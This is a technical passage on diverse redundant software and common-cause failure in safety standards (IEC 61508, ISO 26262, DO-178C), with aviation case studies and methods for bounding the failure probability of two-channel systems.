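Engineers have also struggled with the wording. Ricque (2013), in *HFT and systematic capability in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511*, asked a mailing list of safety specialists about a matching clause for IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard. Ricque read it as a complicated way of saying that both devices must fail before the function does, and asked whether anyone could turn it into a method for designing compliant systems.

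Kenexis doubts the reasoning behind the rule. It disagrees with vendors who say diverse devices make systematic failures unlikely, and prefers to check for human errors at every stage of a project. According to Kenexis, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 defines systematic capability but contains no requirement that uses it.

### The beta factor for hardware

IEC 61508 does provide a number for shared hardware failures. Annex D of Part 6 uses a beta factor (β), the share of a channel's dangerous failures that engineers assume will affect every channel at once. If β is 5%, they assume that one dangerous failure in twenty disables the whole system.

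Engineers estimate β with a scored questionnaire. Its questions cover, for example, whether the channels are physically separate, whether they use different technologies, whether their designers communicated during the work and whether maintenance staff understand common cause failures. More points lead to a lower β. For a one-out-of-two system, β ranges from 0.5% to 5% for the control logic and from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves.

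The 61508 Association's *Reliability*, a guide from an industry group, treats the shared failures as though there were only one channel and the rest as independent. If each channel has a pfd of p, a simplified version of the calculation is

system pfd ≈ ((1 − β) × p)² + β × p

For two channels with a pfd of 10⁻² and a β of 5%, this gives

(0.95 × 10⁻²)² + 0.05 × 10⁻² ≈ 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 5 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁴

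Fully independent channels would give a pfd of 10⁻⁴, so a β of 5% makes the system's pfd about six times higher. Shared failures account for about 85% of the total. If the same 5% of failures also affected a third channel, adding that channel would reduce the pfd only to about 5 × 10⁻⁴. With this β, no number of channels can reduce the pfd below one-twentieth of a single channel's.

The association's fuller formula also allows for faults that stay hidden until the next test, such as a stuck valve. The chance that a channel has such a fault rises from zero just after a test to about twice the average just before the next one. If technicians test both channels on the same day, the channels are least reliable at the same time. This makes joint failures from separate causes a third more likely and raises the system's pfd to about 6.2 × 10⁻⁴. The mathematics is the same as in Eckhardt and Lee's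 model, with the time since the last test replacing the difficulty of the demand.

### Why beta does not measure software faults

IEC (2010) describes Annex D as a method for "hardware-related common cause failures". The calculation starts with the rate of random hardware failures and treats a fraction of them as shared. That rate doesn't depend on how complex the software is or how many faults it contains. For software, IEC relies on the development methods in Part 3.

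If engineers used the questionnaire for software anyway, it could miss large differences in how often pairs of programs fail together. Among Knight and Leveson's programs, version 20 failed every time version 8 did, so the equivalent of β for version 8 was 100%, but it was zero for the many pairs that never failed together. All these programs came from the same procedure, so a questionnaire about how people developed them would have given most pairs similar scores.

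Some engineers do include software in their reliability figures. The *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, sets out a method that counts software and human failures as well as technical ones. The 61508 Association notes that industrial databases often include more than random hardware failures, so operating records can partly support this approach. But a new pair of programs has no operating record, and records from other equipment can't show which demands would make both programs fail.

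### The floor for a single system

The 2010 edition also bars anyone from claiming a pfd below 10⁻⁵ for a single safety system, or fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour if the system is in frequent or constant use. ONR's pfd limit for a computer-based system is ten times higher, at 10⁻⁴.

A single system can have several channels, so a designer can't avoid the floor by adding a second program. IEC regards these figures as the best that relatively complex systems, such as programmable ones, can currently achieve, but accepts that simpler systems may do better.

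Part 3 gives developers no way to calculate how close a piece of software comes to the floor. Ashmore and colleagues quote its Annex C, where IEC concedes that too many factors affect software for any algorithm to combine the recommended techniques correctly in every application. A developer who uses code reviews, static analysis and a diverse second program, for example, can't look up a value for each and add them together.

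### Splitting a requirement between parts of a car

ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the most demanding. Engineers can start with a demanding requirement, divide it between two redundant elements, and develop each element to a lower level, a process called decomposition. Microchip's *System Design Approach* compares decomposition to the combination rule in IEC 61508 and quotes ISO's condition that the elements have "sufficient independence".

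Engineers can split an ASIL D requirement between two ASIL B elements, or between an ASIL C element and an ASIL A element. They can also assign all of it to one ASIL D element and let the other follow ordinary quality management. If A to D count as 1 to 4, the two elements' levels add up to the original level. Two elements at level 2 can therefore meet a level 4 requirement, whereas under IEC 61508 they would reach only level 3. The scales aren't directly comparable, however, because an ASIL doesn't have a pfd band like those in IEC 61508.

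Carmakers must support decomposition with an analysis of dependent failures, which covers shared causes and failures that spread from one element to the other. Running the same software twice isn't enough by itself. Decomposition also leaves the targets for random hardware failures unchanged, so the credit applies only to controlling systematic faults.

### Whether one level is arbitrary

The difference between the two standards supports the objection that one level is as arbitrary as any other number. IEC didn't derive the limit from measurements of joint failure. A pair that shares only a compiler may get the same credit as a pair with nothing obvious in common, if an assessor accepts both as sufficiently independent. The rule can also give no credit for a useful second channel, as when a designer adds an SC 1 element to an SC 2 element.

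However, one level is a modest claim. If both SC 2 elements really have a pfd of 10⁻² or better, the pair needs at most a tenfold improvement to reach 10⁻³, the upper limit for SIL 3. Pairing programs improved reliability by more than that on average in Knight and Leveson's experiment and among the reliable Online Judge programs, but the second version improved it by less in the naval system that Ashmore and colleagues describe. Tenfold is therefore a reasonable guess for an average pair, although some pairs gain nothing.

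The rule also limits the error if the claim of independence is wrong. Suppose two elements, each with a pfd of 10⁻², fail on exactly the same demands. The pair's pfd is then also 10⁻², ten times the upper limit for SIL 3. An engineer who had multiplied the two figures would have claimed 10⁻⁴, which is too low by a factor of 100. If each element had a pfd of 10⁻³, the engineer would have claimed 10⁻⁶, which is too low by a factor of 1,000, but the pair would still be at the upper limit of SIL 3.

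This protection depends on each element deserving its own rating and on the common cause analysis. An assessor who misses a shared misunderstanding may give the extra level to a pair like versions 8 and 20.

The next edition should make that analysis more formal. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 2 keeps a clause on combining elements and adds a mandatory annex on common cause failure analysis, with a list of events that can start such failures. Part 6 will gain methods for estimating β for complex chips and for redundant devices on one circuit board. Voting on the final text of Part 2 (IEC, 2026) closed on 13 November, but the 2010 text remains current. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the new edition's expected publication date.

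The new Part 1 also clarifies how the standard's scope relates to artificial intelligence. The Part 1 changes listed in IEC (2026) include references to outside guidance, but no separate rule for combining AI models.

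## Why avionics guidance gives no number for dissimilar software

Civil aviation grades software by level, as IEC 61508 does, but it doesn't link those levels to failure probabilities. An aircraft maker with two dissimilar programs therefore has no probabilities to multiply. The main credit it can earn is permission to develop one or both programs to a lower level, which saves little work.

### How severity sets the level

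Aviation authorities do have numerical targets for how often aircraft functions may fail. Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that a catastrophic failure, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, should occur no more than about 10⁻⁹ times per flight hour. The figures for hazardous and major failures, which are less severe, are 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵.

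One way to arrive at 10⁻⁹ is to consider a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems and each system could fail catastrophically in ten ways, each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures. Each must then occur less than about once per billion flight hours for the expected total over the fleet's life to stay below one.

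Engineers can compare hardware with these targets because they know how often its parts fail. They have no such figures for software, and Butler and Finelli showed that testing for 10⁻⁹ would take far too long. Authorities instead look at how carefully developers build and check a program. Engineers assign the software a development assurance level according to the severity of the worst failure it could cause or contribute to.

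| Level | Worst failure the software could contribute to | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft can't continue to fly and land safely | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: safety margins fall sharply, or a few occupants suffer serious or fatal injuries | 65 |
| C | Major: the crew's workload rises significantly, or occupants suffer discomfort or injuries | 57 |
| D | Minor: the crew has slightly more to do, such as changing a flight plan | 28 |
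| E | No effect on safety | None |

An objective is something the developer must achieve and document, such as showing which code and tests correspond to each requirement. The counts are from DO-178B, which the American standards body RTCA published in 1992. Its replacement, DO-178C (2011), keeps the same levels but changes some objectives.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept DO-178C as a way to comply with their rules. The FAA does so in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), and EASA in *AMC 20-115D* (2017). Neither agency requires DO-178C, but an applicant who wants to use another method in Europe must show that it keeps the software equally safe.

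Companies assign the levels by following ARP4754, guidelines published by the engineering body SAE International for developing aircraft systems. EASA also accepts these guidelines, as it confirmed in its *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017). The document records a dispute about what the levels mean. EASA had proposed treating confidence in the development process as a safety objective, reasoning that "extremely improbable" corresponds to level A for development errors. Airbus replied that assigning a level is not a safety objective. Boeing warned that readers might infer a relationship between the level and the probability of failure. EASA withdrew the proposal.

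### Why a level has no failure rate

Under DO-178C, safety engineers can't derive a failure rate from a program's software level and use it as they would a hardware failure rate. The committee that prepared the guidance wanted to set numerical requirements and examined methods for estimating the probability of software errors, but concluded that none gave results that deserved enough confidence. A developer may still propose a reliability model, but has to justify it in the certification plan and get the authority's agreement.

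Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give examples of how a long run without failures can mislead. A program that goes wrong when its 16-bit counter returns to zero would work 65,535 times in a row before failing. A program that mishandles leap years, if started on 1 March 2016, would run for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020. Running a thousand copies would not help, because all would fail on the same day. A dissimilar program would help only if its developers had handled leap years correctly.

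This objection is stronger for aircraft than for reactors. Daniels and Tudor accept that a simple interlock with no memory may have the same chance of success every time it runs. Engineers can bring a reactor protection system closer to that condition by resetting it to the same state before each test. A flight control program runs continuously for hours, and values it stores early in a flight can affect what it does later.

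Rushby points out that aviation authorities want more serious failures to be rarer, but their software objectives all concern correctness, and level A just has more of them than level D. It isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate. One possible answer is that extra checking makes a program more likely to have no faults.

### What DO-178C allows for dissimilar programs

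DO-178C calls separately developed programs with the same function "multiple-version dissimilar software." Developers usually can't measure how dissimilar the programs are, so they can't measure how much protection the dissimilarity gives. They normally use dissimilarity as an extra precaution after meeting the verification objectives for the software's level.

Anything the developers do before the programs diverge, such as writing the requirements, can also put the same error in both. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, lists no change to this part of the guidance between the two editions.

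Dissimilar programs can also make the aircraft more likely to lose a function. A monitor typically compares the two outputs and disconnects a computer if they differ by more than a set threshold. Two correct programs may briefly disagree because they round numbers differently or read a sensor at slightly different times. If the threshold is too tight, the monitor will disconnect a working computer. A looser threshold avoids this but lets larger errors through.

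DO-178C does allow some changes to the way developers check dissimilar programs.

| What the developer has to show | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| Different companies designed the processors, and the programs' outputs are equivalent | Replace some checks of each program on its processor with tests that compare the outputs |
| Each program uses a different language, and its compiler comes from a different company | Measure test coverage on the source code, even if parts of the compiled code don't correspond to it directly |
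| The development tools come from different companies and have different designs | Change the process for qualifying the tools |
| Different teams built the simulators, with different requirements, designs, languages and processors | Change the process for qualifying the simulators |

In every case the developer must show that the modified checks would find errors as effectively as the normal checks. The developer must also analyse test coverage separately for each program and show that the programs work together in normal and abnormal conditions. Some of this evidence may be hard to obtain. For instance, if both programs run on the same type of processor, the two simulators may depend on the same information from its manufacturer. The FAA also points out that DO-178C added a note clarifying that the passage on independent teams is not meant to justify a lower software level.

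Dissimilar tools can bring a larger saving. Some developers generate source code from a design model. For level A software, a generator whose output nobody checks needs the most demanding qualification, TQL-1. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) describes an alternative in which a second generator produces the code again and a checker compares the two versions. The original generator then needs no qualification, while the second generator and the checker need only TQL-5, the lowest level.

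The saving is limited because the developer gets credit only for some checks of the source code. The developer must still do the testing that a qualified generator might have reduced, and must separately check matters such as timing. Pothon also reports that a forum of aviation software specialists had trouble agreeing on how to treat dissimilar tools.

### Trading levels between independent programs

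Under DO-178B, if a function could fail only when several programs went wrong, at least one of those programs had to meet the software level for the worst failure, and the others could meet a lower level. DO-178C dropped that passage, and developers now follow the ARP4754 guidelines, which cover the whole system. SAE has since replaced ARP4754A with ARP4754B, for use with ARP4761A, its guide to safety assessment. The combinations below come from Pothon's summary of ARP4754A.

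| Severity of the failure | One item alone could cause it | Two independent items would both have to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A and the other no lower than C, or both at B |
| Hazardous | B | One at B and the other no lower than D, or both at C |
| Major | C | One at C and the other at the level its own effects require, or both at D |

Suppose an aircraft would suffer a catastrophic loss of all pitch control only if two independent programs both went wrong. The developer could build one program to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. Adding a third program wouldn't allow all three to be at level C, because at least one must still be at level A or two at level B.

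Each program must also meet the level for the worst effect it could have by itself. A program that could cause a hazardous failure alone, for example by commanding a violent manoeuvre, needs level B even if the other program is at level A.

Two programs at level B can therefore do a job that would otherwise need level A, a credit of one level, as in IEC 61508. But the levels are so close that the developer saves very little. Under DO-178B, level B has only one objective fewer than level A. The missing objective is a demanding form of testing, in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Across two programs the developer has to meet 130 objectives instead of 66. (The comparison is rough, because the levels also differ in how many objectives need a check by someone outside the development team.)

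To get the lower levels, the developer must justify two forms of independence. Functional independence means the items carry out different functions, so one mistake in the requirements is unlikely to affect both. Independent item development means developers build the items differently, so the items are unlikely to share a mistake in design or code. Two teams that write separate programs from the same requirements may achieve independent item development, but a wrong requirement can still make both programs fail.

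Pothon describes the evidence this might take for two software tools. Different people should develop the tools in separate projects, and may need to use different technical approaches. Neither tool should be able to alter the other's output, and they can't share code libraries. Even using the same programming language might disqualify them, because a faulty compiler could put the same error into both. The developer may also need more records than for an ordinary tool. But an assessor with all this evidence still doesn't know how often the two tools would fail together.

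### The Airbus A320 and the Boeing 777

The A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first civil aircraft with a digital electrical flight control system. Ashmore and colleagues describe its two types of flight control computer. Thomson-CSF made one type, which controls the elevators and ailerons and uses a Motorola 68010 processor. SFENA and Aerospatiale made the other, which controls the spoilers and elevators and uses an Intel 80186. Each type has a control half and a monitoring half that run different software, so there are four programs in all.

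If the two halves of a computer disagree by more than a threshold for long enough, the system disconnects that computer and another takes over. Any one computer can control the aircraft. The rudder and horizontal stabiliser also have mechanical connections, though Airbus took no credit for them when it set the safety objectives for the electrical system.

Airbus developed the software to the most stringent level of the time and treated the differences between the programs as an additional precaution, not as a reason to reduce its work on quality.

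Having two types of computer helped on at least one A320 flight, although the fault was in the hardware. The air conditioning failed, and the aircraft lost both of its elevator and aileron computers because they contained a component that did not fully meet the required temperature range. The spoiler and elevator computers took over. This was the only such case in the A320's first 1.5 million flight hours, up to December 1992.

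The Boeing 777 has three identical primary flight computers, each with three dissimilar processing lanes. The lanes use an Intel 80486, a Motorola 68040 and an AMD 29050, which each need their own compiler. The system takes the middle value of the computers' outputs, so if they command 4.0, 4.1 and 9.7 degrees, it uses 4.1. Taking the middle value would not help if all three computers made the same mistake, so the lanes within each computer also check one another.

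Different teams developed the software for the lanes, but all of them used Ada. Ashmore and colleagues conclude that most of the difference between the lanes comes from the processors and compilers. On the 7J7, an earlier project that led to the 777's flight controls, separate teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that Boeing considered their independence beyond repair. Each answer that clarifies a requirement may also lead the teams towards the same interpretation.

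The 777's safety requirements limited flight computer failures that could prevent continued safe flight to fewer than 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. But this target applied to the computers as a whole, and neither Boeing nor Airbus made a specific claim about how much dissimilar software contributed.

### Three computers fail on landing

On 14 June 2020 a China Airlines Airbus A330 flew from Shanghai to Taipei. As it touched down, its three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously, and the crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. They quickly applied full manual braking and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Ashmore and colleagues, who cite the Taiwanese investigators' report, treat the event as a software failure common to the three computers. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other event of this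 type.

That is an impressive record, but it is weak evidence for the failure rates that aviation requires. By the formula for failure-free tests, 8.7 million flights without a failure would support a claim of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per flight with 99% confidence, which is still far from 10⁻⁹ per hour. The extra computers gave no protection on this landing because all three failed in the same conditions. The crew could stop the aircraft because the manual brakes still worked.

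Even a clean service record may be wrong if nobody notices the failures. Ashmore and colleagues describe another case, in which a military aircraft had gone through rigorous development and thorough testing, and dozens were in service. Engineers then recorded unusually detailed data during a weapons test and found that all the computers on board failed and restarted as the aircraft passed the speed of sound. The pilot had noticed nothing, because the aircraft had enough momentum and mechanical control to coast through the interruption.

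Dissimilar programs may not be the best defence against such brief, unusual conditions. Ashmore and colleagues expect more benefit from detecting the failure and restarting the computers, though they describe their ratings as subjective. But a restart takes time, and an aircraft that has just touched down may not have enough.

### Whether regulators should press for dissimilar software

EASA and the FAA have disagreed about how far to rely on careful development alone. According to Daniels and Tudor, who oppose EASA's position, the agency promotes dissimilar software but stresses that it requires independence, not dissimilarity. At a meeting one of them attended, EASA said it would not accept development and quality assurance as the only protection against a common failure that removes all flight control. The two agencies were trying to align their positions in 2022.

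EASA is concerned that software that has met every objective could still contain a development error, and that one such error could disable every copy of a flight control program. The A330 landing lends some support to this concern, although the aircraft did not lose all flight control.

Daniels and Tudor find the documents behind EASA's position weak. EASA cited a 2014 draft that it never formally issued. The draft relied on a 2006 paper by a group of certification authorities, who later withdrew it. That paper cited three studies by Littlewood and others. Daniels and Tudor think these studies do not support EASA's position, because they leave open how to measure the dependence between programs.

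They also argue that aviation's record shows that careful development is enough. When they wrote, more than 27,000 commercial jets were in service. In nearly thirty years, investigators had not attributed the loss of any passenger aircraft in service to DO-178B or DO-178C software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. However, some of those aircraft, including the A320 family, used dissimilar programs as well as careful development, so the record can't show that careful development alone would have been enough. Rushby suggests that the industry's experience, safety culture and slow pace of change may also deserve some of the credit.

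The critics' strongest evidence is accidents in which software did what its requirements specified. In 1993 an A320 ran off the runway at Warsaw after its spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late, because the software had to wait until both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. Another A320 overran the runway at São Paulo in 2007 after its crew moved only one thrust lever to reverse. The requirements allowed reverse thrust only if both levers were at idle or reverse. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software applied full nose-down trim after a sensor failed.

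A second team working from the same requirements would probably have made each of these mistakes too. The two Airbus aircraft already had dissimilar flight control programs.

Daniels and Tudor would rather see more effort go into requirements and formal methods. They cite a 2018 trial on car software in which people used three methods to look for 48 planted errors. All three methods found every planted error, but a formal tool made by Tudor's company, D-RisQ, found one more error and took 60% to 80% less time. The trial is better evidence that formal methods save time than that they find errors other methods miss, because human reviewers also found all 48.

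Their case against dissimilar software is weaker for mistakes in the code. They cite Knight and Leveson's experiment as evidence that diversity did not achieve what its designers wanted, but pairs of programs from that experiment still failed much less often on average than single programs. They also cite Les Hatton's calculation, from the same data, that a majority vote among three versions improved reliability by a factor of 5 to 9. They call for more research of this kind.

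A manufacturer might satisfy EASA without a second program. The 2014 draft called for some protection against common failures beyond careful development, but did not specifically mention dissimilar software. A mechanical backup like the A320's might qualify if a coding error in the flight computers could not disable it and the crew could fly and land safely with it.

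## Calculating a defensible reliability for a two-channel system

Claim limits and the one-level rule apply to whole classes of systems. An operator may want to justify a higher reliability figure for a particular pair of channels. Researchers have developed several ways to calculate one without assuming that the channels fail independently, but each needs some other assumption or evidence.

### The better channel and the pair as a whole

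The simplest safe figure is the pfd of the better channel, which the pair's pfd cannot exceed. If channel A has a pfd of 10⁻³ and channel B has a pfd of 10⁻², the operator can claim 10⁻³ for the pair, but gets no credit for channel B.

Engineers can also test the pair as a single system, which avoids estimating how dependent the channels are. But the number of failure-free tests required then depends only on the reliability claimed, so diversity doesn't reduce it. An operator who wants to run fewer tests has to use other knowledge about the channels.

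### A backup that may have no faults

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a complicated channel backed up by a very simple one. The idea came from Sizewell B. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults, but the secondary system was simple enough for such a claim to be plausible.

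They call such a backup "possibly perfect". A perfect channel never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it is in service. A program that correctly follows a wrong specification is therefore not perfect.

Engineers estimate the pfd of the complicated channel, A. For the simple channel, B, they estimate the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. This differs from B's pfd, because a program that fails on one demand in a million has a pfd of 10⁻⁶ but a probability of imperfection of 1.

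The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. The system's pfd is therefore at most P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).
4. B is either perfect or imperfect whatever the next demand turns out to be. If A's pfd is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't change the chance that A will fail on that demand. The first factor is therefore just A's pfd.

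This gives

system pfd ≤ pfd(A) × P(B is imperfect)

If A has a pfd of 10⁻³ and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

The fourth step doesn't work for two ordinary pfds, because a failure of B on a particular demand suggests that the demand is hard. Knowing only that B has a fault somewhere gives no information about the current demand.

If a hundred plants had such systems and one of them had an imperfect B, the system would never fail in the other 99. In the plant with the imperfect B, it could fail as often as A does, on one demand in a thousand. The average pfd over all the plants would then be 10⁻⁵, even if no plant had a system with that pfd. The figure combines how often A fails with the operator's uncertainty about whether its plant's B is perfect.

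Evidence that B is perfect might include a machine-checked proof that the program meets a formal specification, good reasons to trust that specification, and tests without a failure. If the final checks find even one fault, the developer can no longer claim perfection and has to replace the channel. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing them.

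### When doubts about the two channels are linked

An assessor doesn't know either probability exactly, and one discovery can change both estimates. For example, if A fails unexpectedly in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the plant. Such a misunderstanding would make a fault in B more likely too.

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood the plant.

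| Did the developers understand the plant? | Assessor's probability | Pfd of A | Probability that B is imperfect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| No | 10% | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻³ |
| Weighted average | | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |

Multiplying the two averages gives about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The correct figure is the average of the products, 10⁻⁴, which is about eight times higher because A and B are both worse in the same case.

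Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability, C, that some shared problem makes the whole system certain to fail:

system pfd ≤ C + (1 − C) × pfd(A) × P(B is imperfect)

The last two figures now apply only if there is no shared problem. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, based on British limits for common cause failure. With 10⁻³ for A and 10⁻² for B, the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the original figure.

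C weakens the claim more when the channels are better. If the figures for A and B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the operator could still claim only about 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby think real common causes might justify a C as low as 10⁻⁷, but they chose a higher value to cover links between the assessor's doubts as well.

A value of 10⁻⁵ for C may not always be high enough. In the table's example, C would have to be about 9 × 10⁻⁵, so an assessor with serious doubts about the requirements can't just adopt 10⁻⁵.

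### Multiplying the claims and adding the doubts

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, avoid having to choose C. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻³ and 95% confident that B's probability of being imperfect is below 10⁻². The assessor can then multiply the two bounds and add the two 5% doubts, and be at least 90% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁵.

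This holds however the doubts are linked, because the chance that at least one claim is wrong can't exceed the sum of the doubts. But it leaves the assessor with less confidence in the result than in each claim. ONR normally wants 95 to 99% confidence, so the assessor would need, for example, 97.5% in each claim to have 95% in the result.

The rule also doesn't limit how bad the system could be if a claim is wrong. In one of Littlewood and Povyakalo's examples, an assessor has 95% confidence that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confidence that B's is below 10⁻². The average system pfd could still be as high as 0.05, because there could be a 5% chance that both channels are useless. If the assessor is also certain that A's pfd is below 10⁻³ and B's is below 10⁻¹, the worst possible average falls to 10⁻⁵ or less.

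An assessor who can describe the full range of likely values for each channel may reach a system figure only slightly worse than the product of the two channel figures. In another example, 90% confidence in 10⁻³ for A and 10⁻² for B supports a system pfd of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, also with 90% confidence, compared with a product of 10⁻⁵.

Littlewood and Povyakalo also show that engineers can multiply the two channels' average figures if they first add one standard deviation of the assessor's uncertainty to each as a margin. For the assessor in the table, this gives about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is safely above the correct 10⁻⁴.

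### Simple monitors

Littlewood and Rushby apply the same reasoning to a complicated system paired with a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the system behaves unsafely. The ARP4754 guidelines allow a similar arrangement, with a level C main channel and a level A monitor. If the monitor has a one in a thousand chance of being imperfect, the rate of undetected failures is at most a thousandth of the main system's failure rate, plus the rate of failures from shared parts such as sensors.

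A monitor can also cause harm by raising a false alarm. In 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor received roll rates above 40 degrees a second. Its designers had considered such readings implausible, so it treated them as an equipment fault and triggered a reset. This temporarily blanked the pilots' main instrument displays during the recovery attempt.

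The readings were real, and the monitor worked as specified. Proving that it met its specification would not have helped, because its designers had chosen a poor sign of equipment failure.

### When both channels are complicated

These results don't apply if both channels are too complicated for anyone to believe that they might be perfect. For such pairs, Littlewood and Povyakalo start with the assessor's confidence that the channels are "not worse than independent", meaning that the pair's pfd is no higher than the product of the channels' pfds. They don't require confidence in exact independence, which is a single point on a continuous range and so has essentially no chance of being true.

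Let d be the assessor's doubt that the pair is this good. In the worst case, the pair's pfd equals the product with probability 1 − d and equals the better channel's pfd with probability d. The average is then

system pfd ≤ (1 − d) × pfd(A) × pfd(B) + d × (pfd of the better channel)

If both channels have a pfd of 10⁻³ and the doubt is 10%, the result is about 10⁻⁴. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a 10% doubt limits the improvement to about a factor of ten, no matter how small the product is. This limit is close to the tenfold rule of thumb for diverse software and to the one level that IEC 61508 allows.

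Testing the pair can improve the figure. If m is the product of the two channels' pfds and the pair passes N tests, the new limit is the highest value of

[(1 − d) × m × (1 − m)ᴺ + d × z × (1 − z)ᴺ] / [(1 − d) × (1 − m)ᴺ + d × (1 − z)ᴺ]

for any z between m and the better channel's pfd. Here z is the pfd the pair might have if it is worse than independent.

After 2,000 tests without a failure, the limit in this example falls from 10⁻⁴ to 2.06 × 10⁻⁵, and the doubt falls from 10% to 3.7%. A pair with a pfd of 10⁻³ would have only about a 14% chance of passing all the tests. The worst case is now a pair with a pfd of about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is high enough to matter but still gives the pair a 34% chance of passing.

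Littlewood and Povyakalo compare their result, 2.06 × 10⁻⁵, with the 99% confidence limit from the tests alone, which is above 2 × 10⁻³. This overstates the method's advantage, because their result is an average, not a confidence limit. An assessor who initially considered every pfd from 0 to 1 equally likely would reach an average of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ after the same tests. Their result is still about 24 times lower, but only because their assessor began with 90% confidence that the channels were no worse than independent.

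They also apply it to the protection system whose engineers multiplied 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻² to claim 10⁻⁶. With those figures, the method can't support the claim after any number of tests unless the doubt is zero, because the product equals the claim and leaves no margin. Littlewood and Povyakalo therefore assume that the engineers' figures were pessimistic, and use lower channel pfds that multiply to 10⁻⁷.

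| Pfds of the two channels | Initial doubt | Failure-free tests needed to claim 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ | 10% | 43,667 |
| 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ | 1% | 1,055 |
| 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² | 10% | 10,642 |
| 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² | 5% or 1% | None |

Even the largest number is about a hundredth of the 4.6 million tests needed to show 10⁻⁶ directly with 99% confidence. For comparison, the British assessment of the EPR involved a proposal for 50,000 tests. The last two rows are less useful because they need a channel with a pfd of 10⁻⁵, which is beyond ONR's limit for a single computer-based system.

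The result also depends heavily on the value chosen for the doubt, and there is very little evidence to support any particular value. Engineers and regulators privately told Littlewood and Povyakalo that they were willing to put a number on their confidence in independence, usually based on how a system was designed and built. But nobody has shown that such numbers are accurate.

The only experimental figure Littlewood and Povyakalo offer comes from Knight and Leveson's programs. For 139 of the 162 pairs, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the programs were no worse than independent, and they turn this into a doubt of about 14%. That would be low enough for some claims. For example, two channels with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ each could support a pfd of 10⁻⁶ after 100,000 failure-free tests if the initial doubt were at most 23%.

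But failing to reject the hypothesis doesn't show that it is true. If the programs had been independent, an average pair would have failed together less than once in the million cases. Many pairs failed too rarely for the test to detect dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo also accept that the students' task was not comparable to a real protection system.

### Putting faults into the programs

Chen and May (2014), in *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution*, try to estimate joint failures by deliberately inserting faults into two finished programs. For each input x, they calculate φA(x), the probability that program A would fail on x if it contained a fault drawn at random from a chosen set. They do the same for program B. If U(x) is how often the input occurs, then

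P(both fail) = sum over all inputs of φA(x) × φB(x) × U(x)

This has the same form as Littlewood and Miller's model, but it averages over faults that one program might contain instead of programs that other teams might have written. Inserting hundreds of faults into a program costs far less than commissioning hundreds of new programs.

Chen and May demonstrated the method on a short C program for one of the Online Judge problems. They used two copies of the program to represent versions by developers who had chosen the same structure. They inserted 105 faults and ran the program on all 2,500 possible inputs for each fault.

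| Faults included | Number of faults | Average failure rate | Improvement from adding the second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 105 | 0.37 | 2.6 times |
| Failure rate below 10⁻¹ | 34 | 0.047 | 3.5 times |
| Failure rate below 10⁻² | 8 | 0.0017 | 1.4 times |
| Failure rate below 10⁻³ | 2 | 0.0004 | None |

If the two copies had failed independently, adding the second would have given a 2,500-fold improvement for the smallest faults. It gave no improvement because both faults caused a failure on the same single input. When Chen and May allowed 10,000 inputs, eight faults had failure rates below 10⁻³, and the improvement was 1.4-fold. The estimate therefore depends on which inputs the engineers include.

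The experiment can't show how much two really different programs would gain, because both copies had the same structure. The formula also treats the fault in each program as a separate random draw, so it leaves out the possibility that one misunderstanding puts matching faults in both. Engineers still have to decide which faults to insert and how likely each one is. Chen and May accept that the problem of choosing a representative sample remains, but now applies to faults instead of programs.

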